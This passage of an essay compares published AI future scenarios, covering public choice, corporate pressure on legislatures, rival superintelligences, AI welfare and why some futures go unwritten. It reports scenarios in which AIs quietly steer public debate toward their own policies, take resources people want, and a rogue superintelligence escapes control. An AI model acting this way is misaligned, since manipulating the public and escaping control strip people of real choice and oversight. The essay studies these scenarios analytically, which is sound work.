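"The Cognitive Revolution" ends with the most ambitious public decision in either set. By 2032 AI has made the world rich, a global consensus forms that humanity must decide what kind of future it wants before doing anything permanent, and people deliberately slow progress. But the AIs that help people discuss their values have already spent years calming public debate and promoting policies of their own, while many citizens have withdrawn from politics into personalised entertainment. Özcan and colleagues don't describe a vote, and the AIs could influence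 the decision without anyone noticing, so it is hard to tell whether the public has chosen this future or merely agreed to it.

"Silicon Blackmail" shows how a legislature could lose control over which laws it passes even while elections continue. Three companies supply AI that businesses and government agencies use daily. When American states propose testing hiring and lending systems for bias, the companies threaten to leave those states. The states might all prefer tougher rules, but none wants to be the one that loses its AI. Congress still holds hearings, but politicians stop passing laws that would lead the companies to retaliate. The scenario suggests that adding a vote isn't enough to make a future legitimate if lawmakers can't withstand the consequences of refusing what the companies want.

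Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest how such a choice might work. Scientists would estimate the benefits and risks of a proposed AI, and politicians, after consulting citizens, would decide how much risk society should accept. Developers could go ahead only if the estimated risk was below that limit. This keeps a question of fact separate from a question of values. But the workshop didn't explore what would happen if Canadians accepted a 1% risk of disaster and Brazilians accepted none, even though a superintelligence would affect both.

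Neither community has portrayed a future in which the public successfully refuses something that experts and governments want. Both do give the public a role. The 2025 statement against superintelligence demands strong public support, and voters influence Plan A through the 2028 American election.

### Several aligned AIs and no dominant state

In this future, several governments would each control an AI that did what they intended, and none could impose its will on the rest. Plan A is the hopeful scenario closest to this, although the United States and China make its most important decisions.

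"Hypercompetition" extends the idea to full superintelligence. In one version, the American and Chinese governments each control a superintelligence. Neither government can be confident of defeating the other without suffering terrible damage, and both AIs might advise their governments that peace is in their interest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this could produce a stable duopoly. The most dangerous time would be before the balance settled, when a government might miscalculate or strike while it still thought it could win.

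In the other version, five companies have superintelligences: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. Control is spread more widely but is no safer, because a few executives command each system and governments either leave them alone or come under their control. Dividing power among many actors therefore doesn't guarantee legitimate oversight.

Both versions also share a technical problem. In the story, an uncontrollable superintelligence is easier to build than a controllable one, and may be stronger because it faces no restrictions. One of the first things people do with a controlled superintelligence is try to prevent anyone from building a rogue one. In a world of many independent powers, all of them would have to cooperate on this and watch each other closely, which may be hard to reconcile with their independence.

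Cass-Beggs and da Mota prefer to have rival governments share a single system. They argue that even an established democracy's checks and balances might fail against a faction that controlled both the army and a superintelligence. An international body with several military powers might hold, because each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the AI. On this view, citizens of democracies might be safer if their own government did not have sole control, which reverses the usual argument for an American lead. But the workshop report gives the idea only a footnote and one line in a list of variants, so nobody has worked out who would give the AI its orders when the members disagreed.

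### How the AIs themselves fare

An ending could be good for people and terrible for the AIs, if AIs can suffer or have interests that matter morally. Authors who took this seriously would have to describe how developers treat the AIs as well as whether the AIs obey.

"The Cognitive Revolution" includes a few such details. Some countries grant AIs formal rights, and children grow up thinking of them as creatures instead of tools. Many AIs have developed a drive to solve difficult mathematical problems, and they sometimes use resources that people want for other purposes. Özcan and colleagues treat this as a loss for humans. If the AIs' interests counted too, the ending would have to include a decision about how much mathematics they were entitled to do, and it would be wrong to assume that they were entitled to none.

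Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that a superintelligence might become conscious, which would raise questions about its rights and wellbeing that their exercise does not address. Yet in describing "Rogue ASI", they write that a rogue AI without conscious experience could spread through the galaxy without creating anything of value, and might prevent the development of "more valuable forms of AI", such as conscious ones. They therefore give AI experience some weight in judging the worst ending, but never use it to judge the better ones.

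Plan A confines expert-level AIs and puts them to work in enormous numbers. This is ordinary caution if the AIs have no experiences, but if they do, the plan might impose a great deal of suffering. The case for confining them would then have to account for that suffering, though the danger of a takeover might still justify confinement. Neither community has written a leading scenario in which people's treatment of AIs could turn a success into a failure.

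### Why these futures are rare

The intended readers explain much of what is left out. RAND advises American officials, and the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly with Washington in mind. The European set, written for European policy-makers, gives Europe a role in most of its endings. Its authors also work in Europe, so it's unclear whether that role reflects their readers or their own background.

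Nationality alone doesn't lead authors to imagine victory for their own country. The Canadians discussed American and Chinese superintelligences at length but did not explore a Canadian one. Canada's alliances did, however, influence their discussion of China. Chinese participants would probably have seen some good in a Chinese lead, and might have been equally gloomy about an American one.

The evidence about funding is weaker. The Canadian think tank has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie, and a branch of the Canadian government co-hosted the workshop. A government sponsor would naturally ask about national security, but the resulting report calls for international control of superintelligence and warns about an American monopoly as well as a Chinese one. Funders may influence which questions researchers ask, but nothing in these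 two sets suggests that a funder ruled out an ending.

The demands of a plot matter more, because parliaments and treaty conferences are slow and an author who wants to keep readers interested will hurry past them. In "Licensed Utopia", the year-long international debate that produces the treaty takes up one sentence, while the escape of a rogue AI gets several paragraphs. Planning exercises have a similar bias for a different reason. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme cases because governments neglect them, so they were unlikely to include a quiet success.

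Some of these futures may also be missing because they are unlikely. Two countries about to gain enormous power seem unlikely to let Kenya or Chile stop them. A public veto has the same problem if companies can move their computers elsewhere. But well-informed people disagree about whether limited AI is unlikely, and nobody knows enough about machine consciousness to dismiss the last future as implausible.

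Scenario writers accept unlikely assumptions when these suit their purpose. Plan A assumes an unusually wise American government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include controllable superintelligence, even though they think human control is highly unlikely, because some companies and policy-makers are counting on it. A writer could likewise assume an unusually wise Chinese government, or a group of middle powers that refuses to be bought off, and then have everyone else behave realistically. Readers might find that the idea fails, but they would at least learn where it fails, which they can't learn from a speech or a list of principles.
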